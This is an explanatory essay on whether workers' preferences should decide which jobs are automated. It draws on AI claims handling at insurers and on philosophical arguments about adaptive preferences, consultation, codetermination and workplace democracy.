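# Should workers' wishes decide which jobs are automated?

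## The question and the forms a say can take

Automation means using a machine or a program to do a task that a person used to do. In most workplaces the employer decides when this happens, and the workers who did the task are told afterwards or, in some countries, consulted first. Labour lawyers, economists and political philosophers have long disputed whether workers' wishes should count, and how much, and the spread of AI through office work has revived the dispute. An insurer's decision about whether software should settle claims is a good first case, because several insurers have already made that decision and some of the results are public.

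### Who gains and who loses

Allianz, a German insurer with about 156,000 employees, uses AI for small claims that arrive in large numbers. A customer uploads an invoice, a program reads it, and AI models check details such as the date and the policy number against the policy. Uncertain cases go to a person. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and customers with simple claims were paid within a few hours. In Australia, the company cut the handling time for small spoiled-food claims from around seven days to less than one.

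Customers gain speed, but their trust has limits. Carrier Management (2025) reported that of 3,000 US drivers surveyed in October 2025, 55% would trust their insurer to use AI to process a claim, but only 40% would trust it to use AI to approve or deny one. Customers also bear AI's mistakes. In TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026), a former claims adjuster, whose job was to investigate claims and work out what the insurer owed, says the payout can be wrong if an AI summary of a medical report omits an important detail. The customer may well blame the adjuster. Insurers' owners collect the savings from AI, although Allianz presents lower costs as an outcome of its AI strategy and not as the starting point.

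Claims staff stand to lose the most. Employment in US claims adjusting fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to federal data cited by TechSpot. In 2024, the same statistical agency had expected it to fall 5% over a decade. AI may not be the only cause, but the jobs site Glassdoor thinks the figures justify adjusters' anxiety about it, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Of the adjusters' reviews on Glassdoor that mentioned AI, 98% were negative, compared with 81% of such reviews across the insurance industry. People who post reviews aren't a random sample, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to how many adjusters dislike the software, but the gap between adjusters and the wider industry is harder to dismiss.

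Cheaper claims handling may make other staff's jobs safer, but it may also show the board what to automate next. Kahl (2026) reports in *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* that Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance arm, is cutting 1,500 to 1,800 of its more than 22,000 positions and has cited AI as a reason. "This could happen to any of us at some point," the unit's chief executive said.

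Jobseekers are easy to forget because nobody in the workplace represents them. Entry-level postings for adjusters have roughly halved. Adjusters learn on the job, so hiring fewer juniors now could leave insurers short of experienced people for complex losses later, according to Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*. That shortage would also hurt customers.

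### Tasks, jobs and the right to decide

A job consists of many tasks, and software usually takes them over one at a time. The Australian system, described in Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, divides a claim for spoiled food among seven AI agents, programs that each do one part of the work. One plans the sequence and another protects the data. Others check whether the policy covers the loss, whether there was a storm, and whether anything suggests fraud. Another calculates the payout, and the last writes a summary for a human claims handler, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish their work in less than five minutes.

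This is automation of the coverage and weather checks, but augmentation for the handler, meaning that a machine or program helps a person who still does the task, here deciding on payment. The label therefore depends on whether one looks at a single check or the whole claim, and it doesn't settle whether the handler is better off. *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". A system that leaves a skilled handler to confirm finished files might fail that test, even with a human in charge of every payment.

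Displacement is the loss of a job or of hours because tasks were automated. It makes the difference between a task and a job matter for what workers want. Suppose ten adjusters each work 40 hours a week, spending four hours on each of five dull tasks and the other 20 on disputed claims. The office also has a backlog of disputed claims that would take another 40 hours a week to clear. Automating any one of the dull tasks frees 40 hours a week, which the adjusters can spend on the backlog, so they all have less dull work and none of them loses a job. Automating all five frees 200 hours, but the backlog takes only 40, leaving a surplus of 160 hours, the equivalent of four full-time jobs.

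An adjuster could therefore consistently favour automating each task on its own and oppose automating all five. This affects how to interpret surveys. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) measured automation desire by asking workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted a system to do one of their tasks completely. The reason supporters chose most often was that it would free their time for high-value work, which is a reason to want the task automated but still keep the job.

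Workers worry about more than losing their jobs. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held with 54 knowledge workers in seven industries. The participants often expected AI to do menial work under human review, but they still feared deskilling and dehumanisation. Beginners can learn a trade by doing its dull tasks.

The employer normally decides whether freed hours lead to better work or fewer workers. Lawyers call this management prerogative, the employer's right to decide how people do their work and with what equipment, unless law or contract limits it. Workers consent to this when they take the job, and the employer doesn't have to ask again before assigning tasks, supervising them or disciplining people who refuse. This makes business sense because a firm that had to renegotiate with every employee whenever circumstances changed would get little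 done. But it also means that the adjuster who agrees to automate a task has no control over how the employer uses the freed hours.

### Evidence, weight and the power to refuse

People who argue that workers should have a say over automation may mean that workers' wishes are useful evidence, that those wishes have moral weight, or that they should decide which jobs are automated. Each claim needs its own argument, because a good argument for one may not support the others.

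Treating workers' wishes as evidence rests on the factual claim that workers know things about the work, or about their own good, that managers do not. TechSpot recounts the case of Ahmad Jackson, an adjuster who worked for an insurer that used AI to take first reports of losses. The system often put claims in the wrong category, and adjusters had to reroute the files and deal with faulty summaries. Jackson would still let AI extend a claimant's rental-car booking, but he would not trust it with anything that takes judgment. A manager choosing software would want to know that, but would also want to check it against the error logs because an adjuster has a job to protect.

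Wishes can also mislead when people don't know what their options are. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, noted that surveys in poor American neighbourhoods had repeatedly found that housewives most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else was on offer, and Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Philosophers call a wish an adaptive preference when a person's limited options have shaped it. An adjuster who asks only for a gentler version of the software may never have thought a different design was possible. Even where workers' wishes are excellent evidence, that gives an employer a reason to ask about them but doesn't oblige the employer to follow them.

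The claim that wishes have moral weight is different, because it does not depend on workers being right about what would be good for them. Suppose an adjuster would be happier in the new job the company offers but does not want it. Someone who thinks the wish has weight will count the refusal as a reason against going ahead, though other benefits may outweigh it. The main rival view in economics is the compensation test, or Kaldor–Hicks standard, under which a change is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. If the software brings owners and customers 10 million euros a year and costs the staff 6 million, it passes even if the staff are paid nothing. The test counts the staff's losses but includes no duty to pay them or seek their agreement, so a defender of moral weight has to explain why they are owed one or the other.

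A stronger claim is that workers' wishes should be decisive, so that a refusal ends the matter. The moral weight of those wishes cannot establish this alone, because the interests of customers and jobseekers also have weight, and there are usually more of them. The claim needs an argument that workers should have the authority to decide. One such argument appeals to domination, which means being subject to someone who can interfere in your life without having to answer for it. On this view, an employer who may automate a job at will has too much power over the person in it, even if the employer is kind and chooses well. Medicine offers a partial parallel, since a patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon knows better. But the patient's refusal mostly concerns the patient's own body, whereas a veto by ten insurance adjusters also keeps thousands of customers waiting for their money.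 Anyone who defends the veto has to address that difference.

### Degrees of say

Law and practice already recognise several arrangements between having no say and having the final say. The European Union's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees (European Union, 2015, consolidated text) defines information as giving employees' representatives data so that they can examine the matter. It defines consultation as "the exchange of views and establishment of dialogue" between those representatives and the employer, and neither definition requires the two sides to agree.

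| Degree of say | What the employer must do | Example at an insurer planning claims software |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Give workers' representatives the facts | The insurer hands over the trial's error rates and the number of posts at risk |
| Consultation | Hear workers before deciding, with freedom to decide against them | Staff object to automatic rejections; the insurer listens and goes ahead |
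| Bargaining | Negotiate with a union in good faith | The two sides agree on retraining and severance pay |
| Codetermination | Obtain the agreement of workers' representatives, or give them seats on the body that decides | Staff representatives and managers jointly settle which claims the software may handle |
| Veto | Give up the change if workers refuse consent | Staff refuse automated fraud scoring, and the insurer drops it |

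Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and an employer over a binding agreement on pay and conditions. It differs from consultation chiefly because the union can strike. How much say it gives workers also depends on which subjects the parties must bargain over. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home and discharged its workers there, about 35 people, on three days' notice. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of ending the contract but not over the decision to end it. The Court wrote that Congress had never expected the union to become "an equal partner in the running of the business enterprise". It expressly took no view on automation, leaving later cases to be decided on their particular facts.

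Codetermination often runs through a works council, a body elected by the staff of a workplace with legal rights to information, consultation and some joint decisions. Like a veto, it requires both sides to agree before anything happens, but unlike a veto, it can be overridden in a deadlock. Where codetermination applies to German works councils, a conciliation board can impose a settlement, and worker members on a company's board may simply lose the vote. One institution can also have different degrees of say on different questions, so having a works council does not establish how much power the staff have over a given piece of software. Allianz Partners negotiated with its works councils for six months before it announced its cuts, and the terms that Kahl reports, including severance agreements and early retirement, concern how people will leave.

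Scales of this sort owe much to Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which those in power only pretend to involve people. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because the powerful keep the right to decide. Real power begins with partnership and rises through delegated power to citizen control. She wrote about city planning, though she named big business as a likely next target. Her ladder is deliberately provocative, and she ranks consultation low because she assumes that participation is power. Someone who wants workers' wishes only as evidence could be content with a well-run consultation.

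Her remark that people informed late in planning have little chance to influence the plan applies to any degree of say. Staff with a veto over finished software can only accept or reject it. Participatory design, in which developers build a system together with the people who will work with it, involves those people while the choices are still open. It may give them no formal power and still change more of what they end up working with than a veto would.

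### From the workplace to national law

Workers' wishes could guide decisions at several levels, and the level affects whose wishes count. At the workplace, an insurer's adjusters negotiate with their employer about one system. They know the work, but their employer can answer that a rival will automate anyway and undercut it. A sector-wide agreement weakens that argument because it binds the rivals that sign it, but the same rules then have to fit both a small pet insurer and an industry giant.

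Public research funding acts earlier, by influencing which tools get built. A funding agency could, for example, give priority to tasks that workers want automated but that current systems cannot yet do well, which Shao and colleagues call the "R&D Opportunity Zone". The case for public money is that private developers will not build enough of what helps workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue this in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, and blame misaligned incentives, path dependence and a widespread pro-automation ideology. Their nine policy directions include targeted investments in health care and education.

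Others of the nine, such as tax reform and legal protection for workers' expertise, are matters of national law, as are the rules on whether an employer must inform, consult or bargain at all. The electorate for these decisions is everyone, including customers who want their claims paid the same day and jobseekers, who have no vote in any works council. A person might, without contradiction, want adjusters to have a strong say over how their own office uses software and a much weaker one over whether the country's insurers may use it.

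## Workers' wishes as evidence of what is good for them

An employer who does not intend to give workers a veto may still want to know what they think, because their objections may be the earliest sign that new software will make their lives worse.

1. Work affects how well a person's life goes, through the pay and through what the person does all day.
2. The people who do the work know its content better than anyone else.
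3. So their wishes about automating it are evidence of what automation would do to their lives.

For a worker's wish about automation to show what is good for him, he has to know the jobs he is comparing, want what is good for him and say so truthfully. A claims adjuster knows his present job thoroughly but knows hardly anything about the one that will exist once the software arrives. The political theorist Goodin (1995), in *Liberalism and the best-judge principle*, defends only a cautious version of the idea that people are the best judges of their own interests. He thinks they usually are, but he treats this as an empirical claim, which fails in certain kinds of case. People judge badly when they have to weigh probabilities or think about the distant future, and a worker considering automation has to do both.

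Even an employer who doesn't care about the staff's happiness has a reason to ask workers what they want, because they know how the job is done in practice. Suppose the written procedure tells a clerk to match each repair invoice to a claim, but one garage always bills in two parts, so the clerk waits for the second part before entering anything. Software built from the written procedure will pay the first part and query the second. The economist Spencer (2023), in *Technology and work*, argues that workers will have ideas about which problems at work need solving, and possibly how to solve them, so they should be involved early in innovation. He gives little support for this, though the adjusters who had to reroute claims that an AI intake system had misfiled are an example.

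This argument supports asking workers what they know, and only indirectly supports asking what they want. The clerk's warning about the garage is just as useful if the clerk would love to be rid of the invoices. The clerk's knowledge is also partial, since the clerk may not see what happens to the file afterwards or know how much time the software would save across twenty offices.

### What work gives besides pay

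Economists have traditionally treated work as a burden that people bear for income. Spencer (2022), in *Automation and Well-Being*, traces this view from Adam Smith's "toil and trouble" to the modern model in which people trade leisure against earnings. The model allows for people who enjoy their work, since they accept lower pay for an interesting job and employers have to pay more to fill a dull one. If labour markets worked like that, nobody would need to ask workers about automation. Anyone who disliked the new software would leave or demand a higher wage, and employers could learn workers' preferences from the resignations.

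The philosophers Gheaus and Herzog give reasons to doubt this model in *The goods of work (other than money!)*. Changing jobs is hard for a person with a family, a house and ties to a town, so the employer can let the job get worse without losing that person. Jobs often change unpredictably in mid-career, when moving is hardest. And the worst-paid jobs tend to be less attractive in other ways too, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. An adjuster who stays on after software has made the work duller may therefore be unhappy with the job, and the employer won't find out without asking.

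Gheaus and Herzog sort the goods that work offers besides money into four kinds. Excellence means developing a skill and achieving something with it. Social contribution means doing something useful for other people. Community means working together with others on fairly free and equal terms, and recognition means having their regard. A job can supply some of these without the rest. A lonely gravedigger contributes to society but has no company, while people who make cheap decorations may have good company but little chance to develop a skill. Gheaus and Herzog also imagine a team of insurance brokers who devise a product that treats customers better but get no recognition for it, because insurers have a bad reputation and the product is hard to explain. Wages can't buy any of these goods, and someone with a full-time job and children has little time left to find them elsewhere.

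Automation can remove one of the goods of work and leave the others. If software writes the letters to claimants, an adjuster may lose the part of the day spent helping somebody and keep the part that takes technical skill. How bad that is depends on which of the two matters more. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for overlooking the special importance of doing good for others. On that view, most people want self-realisation at work only if they want part of their lives to be about other people's good, so losing the chance to help claimants would be worse than losing the technical work. Employers can't learn from time sheets which part a particular adjuster would miss, but they can ask the adjuster without first settling this dispute.

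### Less work, better work or no work

Spencer thinks technology should reduce work and improve it, with shorter hours, less drudgery, and more time for the tasks people find worth doing. Software can have the opposite effect without eliminating any jobs if it speeds up the work or takes away people's discretion over how to do it. Spencer doesn't expect employers to pursue these goals unprompted, because they choose technology without direct regard to workers' well-being. His remedy is more workplace democracy, and the case for it doesn't depend only on whether workers' wishes are good evidence of what is good for them.

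Post-work theorists hold that work is bad in itself, that machines should take over as much of it as possible, and that a universal basic income should replace wages. Their predecessors include John Stuart Mill, who preached a "Gospel of Leisure" against the "Gospel of Work", and John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that by 2030 people would work fifteen hours a week and spend the rest of their time on things they chose for their own sake. If the post-work theorists are right, a worker who wants to keep a task has probably misjudged how good life could be without it.

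Spencer replies that they exaggerate the harms of work and forget that people can be free and creative while doing it. He also points out that unemployed people lose skills, company and a sense of purpose as well as income. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from societies in which people without jobs are usually poor and often ashamed. Spencer concedes in a footnote that a generous basic income would lessen the guilt and anxiety of not working. He still expects people to want meaningful work. This is plausible, but data on today's unemployed people can't prove it.

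Both sides would automate drudgery, but they disagree about the tasks people like. Workers' wishes are especially informative about those tasks, because an outsider can't tell from a task's title whether it is satisfying or tedious. Spencer, however, doesn't take workers' reports at face value. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who want to preserve jobs, cite an Amazon warehouse worker's pride in his work. Spencer answers with evidence of high work intensity and injuries in such warehouses. He judges well-being by objective conditions, and observes that a sweatshop job may be the best option workers have and still leave them badly off. Someone who agrees with him can use workers' wishes as evidence, but will also want to see injury rates, hours and pay.

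### Saying what one wants

In *Anti-preferences*, the legal scholar Kreitner distinguishes choices, preferences and welfare, and warns against relying on preferences wherever the gap between any two of them can't be bridged. A staff survey can go wrong because workers may misstate what they want, or may want something that isn't good for them.

People sometimes have a reason to misstate their wishes. Elster (1986), a social theorist, notes in *The Market and the Forum* that expressing a preference is an action, and that a false answer may serve a person better than a true one. Adjusters who expect to negotiate over severance pay might exaggerate their dislike of the software. Others might praise it because the manager who bought it will read their replies. Elster sees no neat technical solution, because the methods of collective choice in which honesty is always the best strategy are unattractive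 in other ways.

Workers flatter less when they answer anonymously. Asking for their reasons also reduces exaggeration, because an employer can check, for example, whether a program misfiles one claim in ten. Goodin regards strategic distortions as short-lived because they change with the circumstances, so it also helps to ask workers more than once, when different things are at stake.

Open discussion might help too. Elster examines, with sympathy but many reservations, a view he associates with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that public debate improves people's preferences. A speaker at a meeting can hardly defend a plan by saying it suits him, so he has to appeal to something the others care about, and in time he may come to believe what he says. Elster thought that much of his discussion fitted a firm or a local community better than a whole country, but he worried that the people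 who take part are disproportionately privileged, which in an office would mean the senior staff. Goodin cites anthropologists who watched village meetings in Thailand, where people voted on public works substantially differently from how they had said they would, because their concern for the community grew as they talked.

That change may improve a decision that affects the whole office, but it makes the answers worse evidence of welfare, because only the private, selfish answer shows what automation would do to the adjuster's own life. An employer who wants both kinds of answer should run the survey before the meeting.

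A worker who says no because he fears losing his job is telling the truth about what he wants, given what he expects to happen, even if his fear looks like another distortion. If the fear is well founded, he may be right to say no. The difficulty is working out what he objects to, which isn't only the loss of money. A post on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog attributes the fear of unemployment partly to the prospect of losing the chance to take part and contribute. Workers can also underestimate the risk. Goodin describes a tendency to assume "it will never happen to me" even when the odds don't justify it. A worker who welcomes the software may not have noticed the threat to his job, so an employer should question enthusiasm as closely as fear.

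### Wanting what is good for one

An honest wish can rest on a mistake, and many workers have only a vague idea of what a new system can do. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B, although B won't work and medicine A is the best treatment. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. Harsanyi held that ethics and welfare economics should go by informed preferences.

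Harsanyi's account of preferences limits when this idea can justify overruling people. A considered preference depends on which features of an outcome a person cares about and which features the person believes it has. Whether the outcome has those features is a question of fact. An adjuster may oppose claims software because she thinks it will reject claimants without human review, and if she is wrong, her employer can show her. If she learns that a person will review every rejection and still dislikes the software because she wants to make the decision herself, her employer may disagree with her but has no factual error to correct.

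Nobody can observe an informed preference. Harsanyi himself calls it a theoretical construct, and an employer can always claim that the staff would agree if they knew more. A rough substitute is to let people use the system for a month and then ask them again. A month may be too short, though, because tastes change with practice. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who takes up mathematics only as a tool and comes to enjoy it for its own sake. An adjuster might likewise grow to like supervising software, or find after a year that she misses the checks she used to complain about.

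Goodin would discount some of a person's wishes on the strength of their other wishes. In *Laundering preferences* he proposes that decision-makers should refuse to count certain preferences at all, and he looks for grounds that the person could accept. Sometimes a choice misrepresents a preference because the person lacked information or wanted to avoid responsibility. People also have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. Others have aims that imply a preference they don't acknowledge. For example, a driver who won't wear a seat belt has plans that depend on staying healthy. Goodin's remaining grounds concern other people. Members of a group may agree to drop their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does, and decision-makers who count wishes out of human sympathy have no reason to count sadistic ones.

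An adjuster who plans to stay in insurance for twenty years, but keeps putting off learning the new system, might accept that her reluctance should count for less than her plans. It is harder to settle who should make that judgment. Goodin had in mind public officials, who have no personal stake and must answer to voters. An employer who will save the adjuster's salary has a large stake and can't be voted out by the staff, so Goodin's argument doesn't justify management in laundering workers' preferences. It might justify a regulator in doing so, but it would fit a works council less well, because the members are elected but have their own jobs to protect.

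### Adaptive preferences and the desire to work

Information may not help much if people have already adjusted their wishes to what they can get. Elster illustrates such adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An economist who went by the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, even though he thinks them sour only because he can't have them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have discussed similar adjustments among poor people and women. In *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, the philosopher Cholbi (2018) takes examples from them, including people who reject a diagnosis and so go without medical care, and workers who accept less pay than the other sex gets for the same labour.

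Adaptation can lead office workers to want too much automation or too little, so knowing that a wish is adaptive isn't enough to tell which. Someone who has copied figures for fifteen years may have stopped imagining a better job, and so oppose automating the copying. A colleague who has given up hope of influencing the company's plans may say that the new software sounds fine. Elster's list of influences that undermine a preference includes both obsession with novelty and unreasonable resistance to it.

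Cholbi goes much further, arguing that the desire to work is itself an adaptive preference. He accepts that adjusting one's desires to circumstances can be sensible, as when a person stops wanting to go to a favourite coffee shop that has closed. He considers a preference suspect when it formed under unjust conditions and the person finds the alternatives unthinkable, and he believes the desire to work meets both criteria. Nearly everyone has to work to live decently, many remain poor despite working, and employers subject workers to drug tests and surveillance that they would hardly tolerate elsewhere. Most people can conceive of a life without work but don't regard it as a possibility for themselves.

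Cholbi also has to show that injustice caused the desire to work, rather than merely being present when it formed. He looks for a general judgment that isn't supported by the particular judgments it should rest on. He cites an American study from 2008 in which 51% of workers were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, although fewer than half were very satisfied with any of six aspects, including hours, income and pensions. He infers that people love work in the abstract but are disappointed by most of what it involves. He concludes that governments facing a future with fewer jobs should give the desire to work less weight than ordinary desires and help people lose it gradually, for example by shortening the working week and putting less emphasis on vocational goals in schools.

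The study can't support that much, because being satisfied with a job is a lower bar than being very satisfied with its hours, and a consistent person could give both answers. The six aspects also leave out most of what Gheaus and Herzog list. A nurse might complain about all six and still have excellent reasons for wanting the job, because the patients get better and the colleagues are good company. Cholbi mentions another survey, of more than 3,000 Americans, in which four out of five called their work meaningful in some way despite widespread complaints about pressure and conditions. He takes this as more evidence of the mismatch, but it could just as well mean that people value things about work that questions about hours and benefits don't cover.

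Cholbi acknowledges that some philosophers don't think a preference is suspect merely because it is adaptive, and that skilled, well-paid or unionised workers may have fair conditions. His argument reasonably challenges the assumption that everyone must have a job, but it has much less force against an adjuster's wishes about particular tasks. An adjuster who would let software extend a rental-car booking but not judge an injury claim has evidently compared alternatives. If the range of alternatives was too narrow, Cholbi's remedy, borrowed from the philosopher Serene Khader, is to show people other possibilities so that they can examine their preferences. Workers who have seen only one design should see another before anyone relies on their answers.

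### A clerk who wants to keep a tedious task

Suppose a clerk in a claims office spends half of each week typing figures from repair invoices into a database, which she finds tedious. She spends the other half answering calls from garages and helping new colleagues, which she enjoys, but only the typing justifies her post in the budget. When a survey asks her to rate from 1 to 5 how much she wants the typing automated, she answers 1.

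In Harsanyi's terms, the clerk values typing purely as a means, although someone reading the result might think she likes it. The philosopher Heathwood argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that it matters for well-being whether someone is genuinely attracted to a thing or wants it only in the behavioural sense of being disposed to try to get it. The clerk would fight to keep the typing but isn't attracted to it at all. Her answer is evidence of how much she values her job and of what she expects her employer to do with the hours the software frees.

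Suppose her pay is worth 10 to her, the calls and colleagues are worth 4 more than whatever she would do with the time if she had it free, and the tedium of typing subtracts 2. If she keeps the typing, she has 10 + 4 − 2 = 12. If the software takes over the typing and she keeps the post, she has 14. If she loses the post and has no other income, she has 0.

Suppose she puts the chance of losing the post at 30%. Automation is then worth 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 to her, which is less than 12, so she is right to say no. She should say no whenever she puts the risk above one in seven, because at one in seven the expected loss (14 ÷ 7 = 2) equals the tedium she would escape.

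Now suppose that her income is secure, so she has the 10 with or without the post. Automation is then worth 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 12.8, and she should say yes, although the typing and the software are the same as before. She would still say no if she put the risk of losing the post above one half, because she would be too likely to lose the calls and the colleagues.

| What is guaranteed | Keep the typing | Automate it, 30% risk to the post | Automate it, 60% risk to the post |
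|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Her income | 12 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Her post | 12 | 14 (no risk) | 14 (no risk) |

Most of the philosophical disagreement concerns the 4. Post-work theorists expect it to fall to zero or below once people have money and free time. If so, a secure income would be enough to make her welcome the software at any level of risk. Cholbi would suspect that a culture obsessed with work has inflated it. Spencer suggests in a footnote that it would shrink, but not disappear, as the stigma of not working faded. If he is right, and what remained was more than the 2 subtracted for tedium, losing the post would leave her worse off than she is now, even with her wages replaced.

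Her employer could learn a lot by asking her the question as things stand, then supposing her income were safe, and then supposing her job were safe. A manager who skips this and automates the typing because the worker hates it would be ignoring the much stronger wish that made her put up with it. If the manager won't promise to keep her on, she has good reason to stand by her answer of 1.

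## The democratic case for a say over technology at work

Voters sometimes misjudge their interests, and democracies let them vote anyway. Some political philosophers think workers have a similar claim to help govern the place where they work, whether or not they judge well. The clerk who wants to keep her typing, for example, may be refusing a safe and better post only because she can't picture it. Her wish would then be poor evidence of what is good for her, but on this view she would still have a claim to a say.

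In *Firms, States, and Democracy*, the philosopher González-Ricoy (2014) defines workplace democracy as management in which workers have rights of control over the firm. This covers anything from seats on the board to worker-owned cooperatives, but not arrangements in which workers are only informed or consulted. The literature on workplace democracy rarely considers automation, as Mardosas (2024) remarks in *Automation and Workplace Democracy*, so its arguments need some adapting before they apply to a decision about software.

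### Firms as small states

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, argued in 1985 that anyone who accepts democracy in the state must accept it in firms as well. Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras later defended the comparison against its main critics. In outline it runs:

1. Managers resemble state officials in that they have continuing power over people whose lives their decisions shape.
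2. In a state, that is enough to justify democracy.
3. Firms have no other feature that defeats the justification.
4. So firms should be democratic too.

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. One executive dismissed the idea with "What? And let the monkeys run the zoo!" Adjusters lack the training to judge a fraud-detection model, but most voters can't judge monetary policy either. States leave that to central bankers, and a democratic firm could likewise leave technical matters to specialists.

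A better objection is that owners put up the money and lose it if the firm fails. Defenders of the comparison reply that citizens contribute unequally to the state's revenue and still have equal votes, but paying tax isn't much like investing. A stronger reply is that owning the computers in a claims office doesn't by itself give anyone the right to command the people who use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher McMahon, who pointed out that lending friends a car doesn't give the owner authority over everything they do with it. Workers also carry risk. An investor can spread savings over fifty insurers, but an adjuster usually has one job and skills that fit it. Owners still have a claim to a share in decisions that could ruin them, but these points undermine their claim to decide alone.

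Critics also point out that firms can't imprison people and have much narrower purposes than states. González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, answers that governments do many things without force, such as making a public apology, and nobody exempts those from democratic control. He concedes more on the second point, since a manager can ban a crucifix at work but not a religion. Even so, managers decide when, how and with whom people spend half their waking day, and they set the aims of the work, whereas a state is supposed to leave citizens free to pursue their own aims.

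The narrow purpose of firms matters more for automation than for bullying or surveillance. An insurer exists to handle claims, so choosing the tools for that is close to its core business. González-Ricoy accepts that managers need the freedom to redeploy staff quickly, and he thinks elected representatives can protect workers better than a vote on every decision. The comparison therefore supports codetermination through seats on the board, with managers still choosing most of the software. Other considerations, such as a heavy loss of investment, can outweigh this support, though the studies he cites found no such loss from codetermination.

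### Power without accountability

The argument from domination doesn't need firms to resemble states in general. Republicans, as political philosophers call its defenders, regard even a slave with a kind master as unfree. González-Ricoy (2014), in *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy*, also imagines a wife who lives entirely on her husband's income. He shares it and treats her as an equal, but she will still be careful about contradicting him on how to spend it. Applied to work, the argument has these steps:

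1. People are unfree to the extent that others can interfere in their choices without having to take their interests into account.
2. Managers have such power over whatever contracts and laws leave open, and no contract or law can settle everything in advance.
3. The possibility of resigning doesn't reliably restrain them.
4. A binding say for workers does.
5. So workers need a binding say to be free.

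New technology clearly illustrates the second step, since nobody who hired an adjuster twenty years ago could have written terms for today's claims software. It can also affect workers at each of the levels that González-Ricoy takes from the political theorist Nien-hê Hsieh. Managers can use software to tell an adjuster which file to open next, or to change the conditions of the job, such as shift times. They can also make an investment plan that closes the adjuster's office as a side effect.

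Some republicans would rely on regulation instead. González-Ricoy compares this to a constitutional monarchy in which subjects have rights but no vote. A law can require a human to review every rejected claim, but legislators can't foresee which checks an insurer will automate next year or how the change will affect the people who did them. González-Ricoy doesn't think staff surveys and suggestion schemes are enough either, because people in charge tend to assume they already know what their subordinates want. Giving workers a binding say requires managers to find out what those workers want.

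It's less clear that this requires sharing the decision. Hsieh defends a more modest arrangement in which workers can demand reasons for managers' decisions and contest them. If a tribunal could overturn badly justified decisions, managers would have to answer for them, which would remove much of the domination. But a tribunal can judge whether a program discriminates much more easily than whether an insurer should base its strategy on it, so the case for codetermination is stronger on strategic questions. A staff veto would go too far, because it could let workers ignore everyone else's interests, which is the kind of power republicans object to in employers.

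### Leaving and consenting

A worker who dislikes the software can resign. The philosopher Richard Arneson regards this as the most important difference between firms and states, and the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz thought the freedom to resign left employers with no authority. In their view, telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you one brand of tuna rather than another, since either side can end the relationship at any time. But only the manager can dismiss the other person and stay in the firm.

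Besides family and home, González-Ricoy lists other things that make quitting hard: skills that are useful only in the present firm, ties to colleagues and customers, the search for another job, and the loss of self-respect that can come with having none. This reply holds only where leaving is hard. González-Ricoy admits that an experienced surgeon in Rotterdam, unlike an unskilled worker in bankrupt Detroit, might find a similar job across the street and may need no protection beyond the right to leave.

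Two other replies hold even if workers can easily leave their jobs. In the first, every island in an archipelago has a dictator and open borders, so the inhabitants can leave, but only for another dictatorship. This shows that being free to quit does little for workers when all employers behave alike, but the example doesn't apply where some behave better. González-Ricoy's comparison with towns applies more widely. Moving to the next town is much easier than emigrating, but people still expect to elect their mayor, because the mayor has power over them for as long as they stay.

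Automation can make it harder for workers to leave a job just when they most need the option. Adjusters replaced by one insurer can apply to its rivals, but this helps little if all the insurers are cutting the same jobs within the same two years. US claims adjusting jobs fell 21% in a single year, which suggests that even experienced adjusters may have lost much of their bargaining power.

A basic income would make it easier to resign, and some republicans favour one for that reason. Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, objects that it frees people from having to work but doesn't protect them at work. That is true of the clerk, who would keep her income but lose the calls and the colleagues. But an employer has much less power over people who can afford to quit, so a basic income would reduce domination more than Capasso allows.

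Workers who sign an employment contract agree to follow instructions that nobody has yet written, which weakens the objection that they have already consented to their employer's decisions about technology. Power that begins legitimately can also be unaccountable later. González-Ricoy gives the example of a people that votes for an all-powerful president with life tenure. Even if the vote makes the office legitimate, the office isn't democratic. The law already restricts labour contracts too. Anderson (2015), in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*, lists limits that US law places on employers, including minimum wages, overtime pay and a duty to bargain in good faith. Someone who accepts those limits can't reject a say over technology merely because it restricts freedom of contract. They would have to show that this restriction does more harm than the others.

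### When the decision ends the job

A right to help govern a workplace might not cover a decision to remove someone from it. Critics of corporate power often describe dismissal as exile, which democracies don't normally let a majority impose on a citizen. If firms were like states in this respect, every redundancy would be wrong, and a firm that can never shrink would be very hard to run. The comparison with states is therefore least helpful when workers are displaced.

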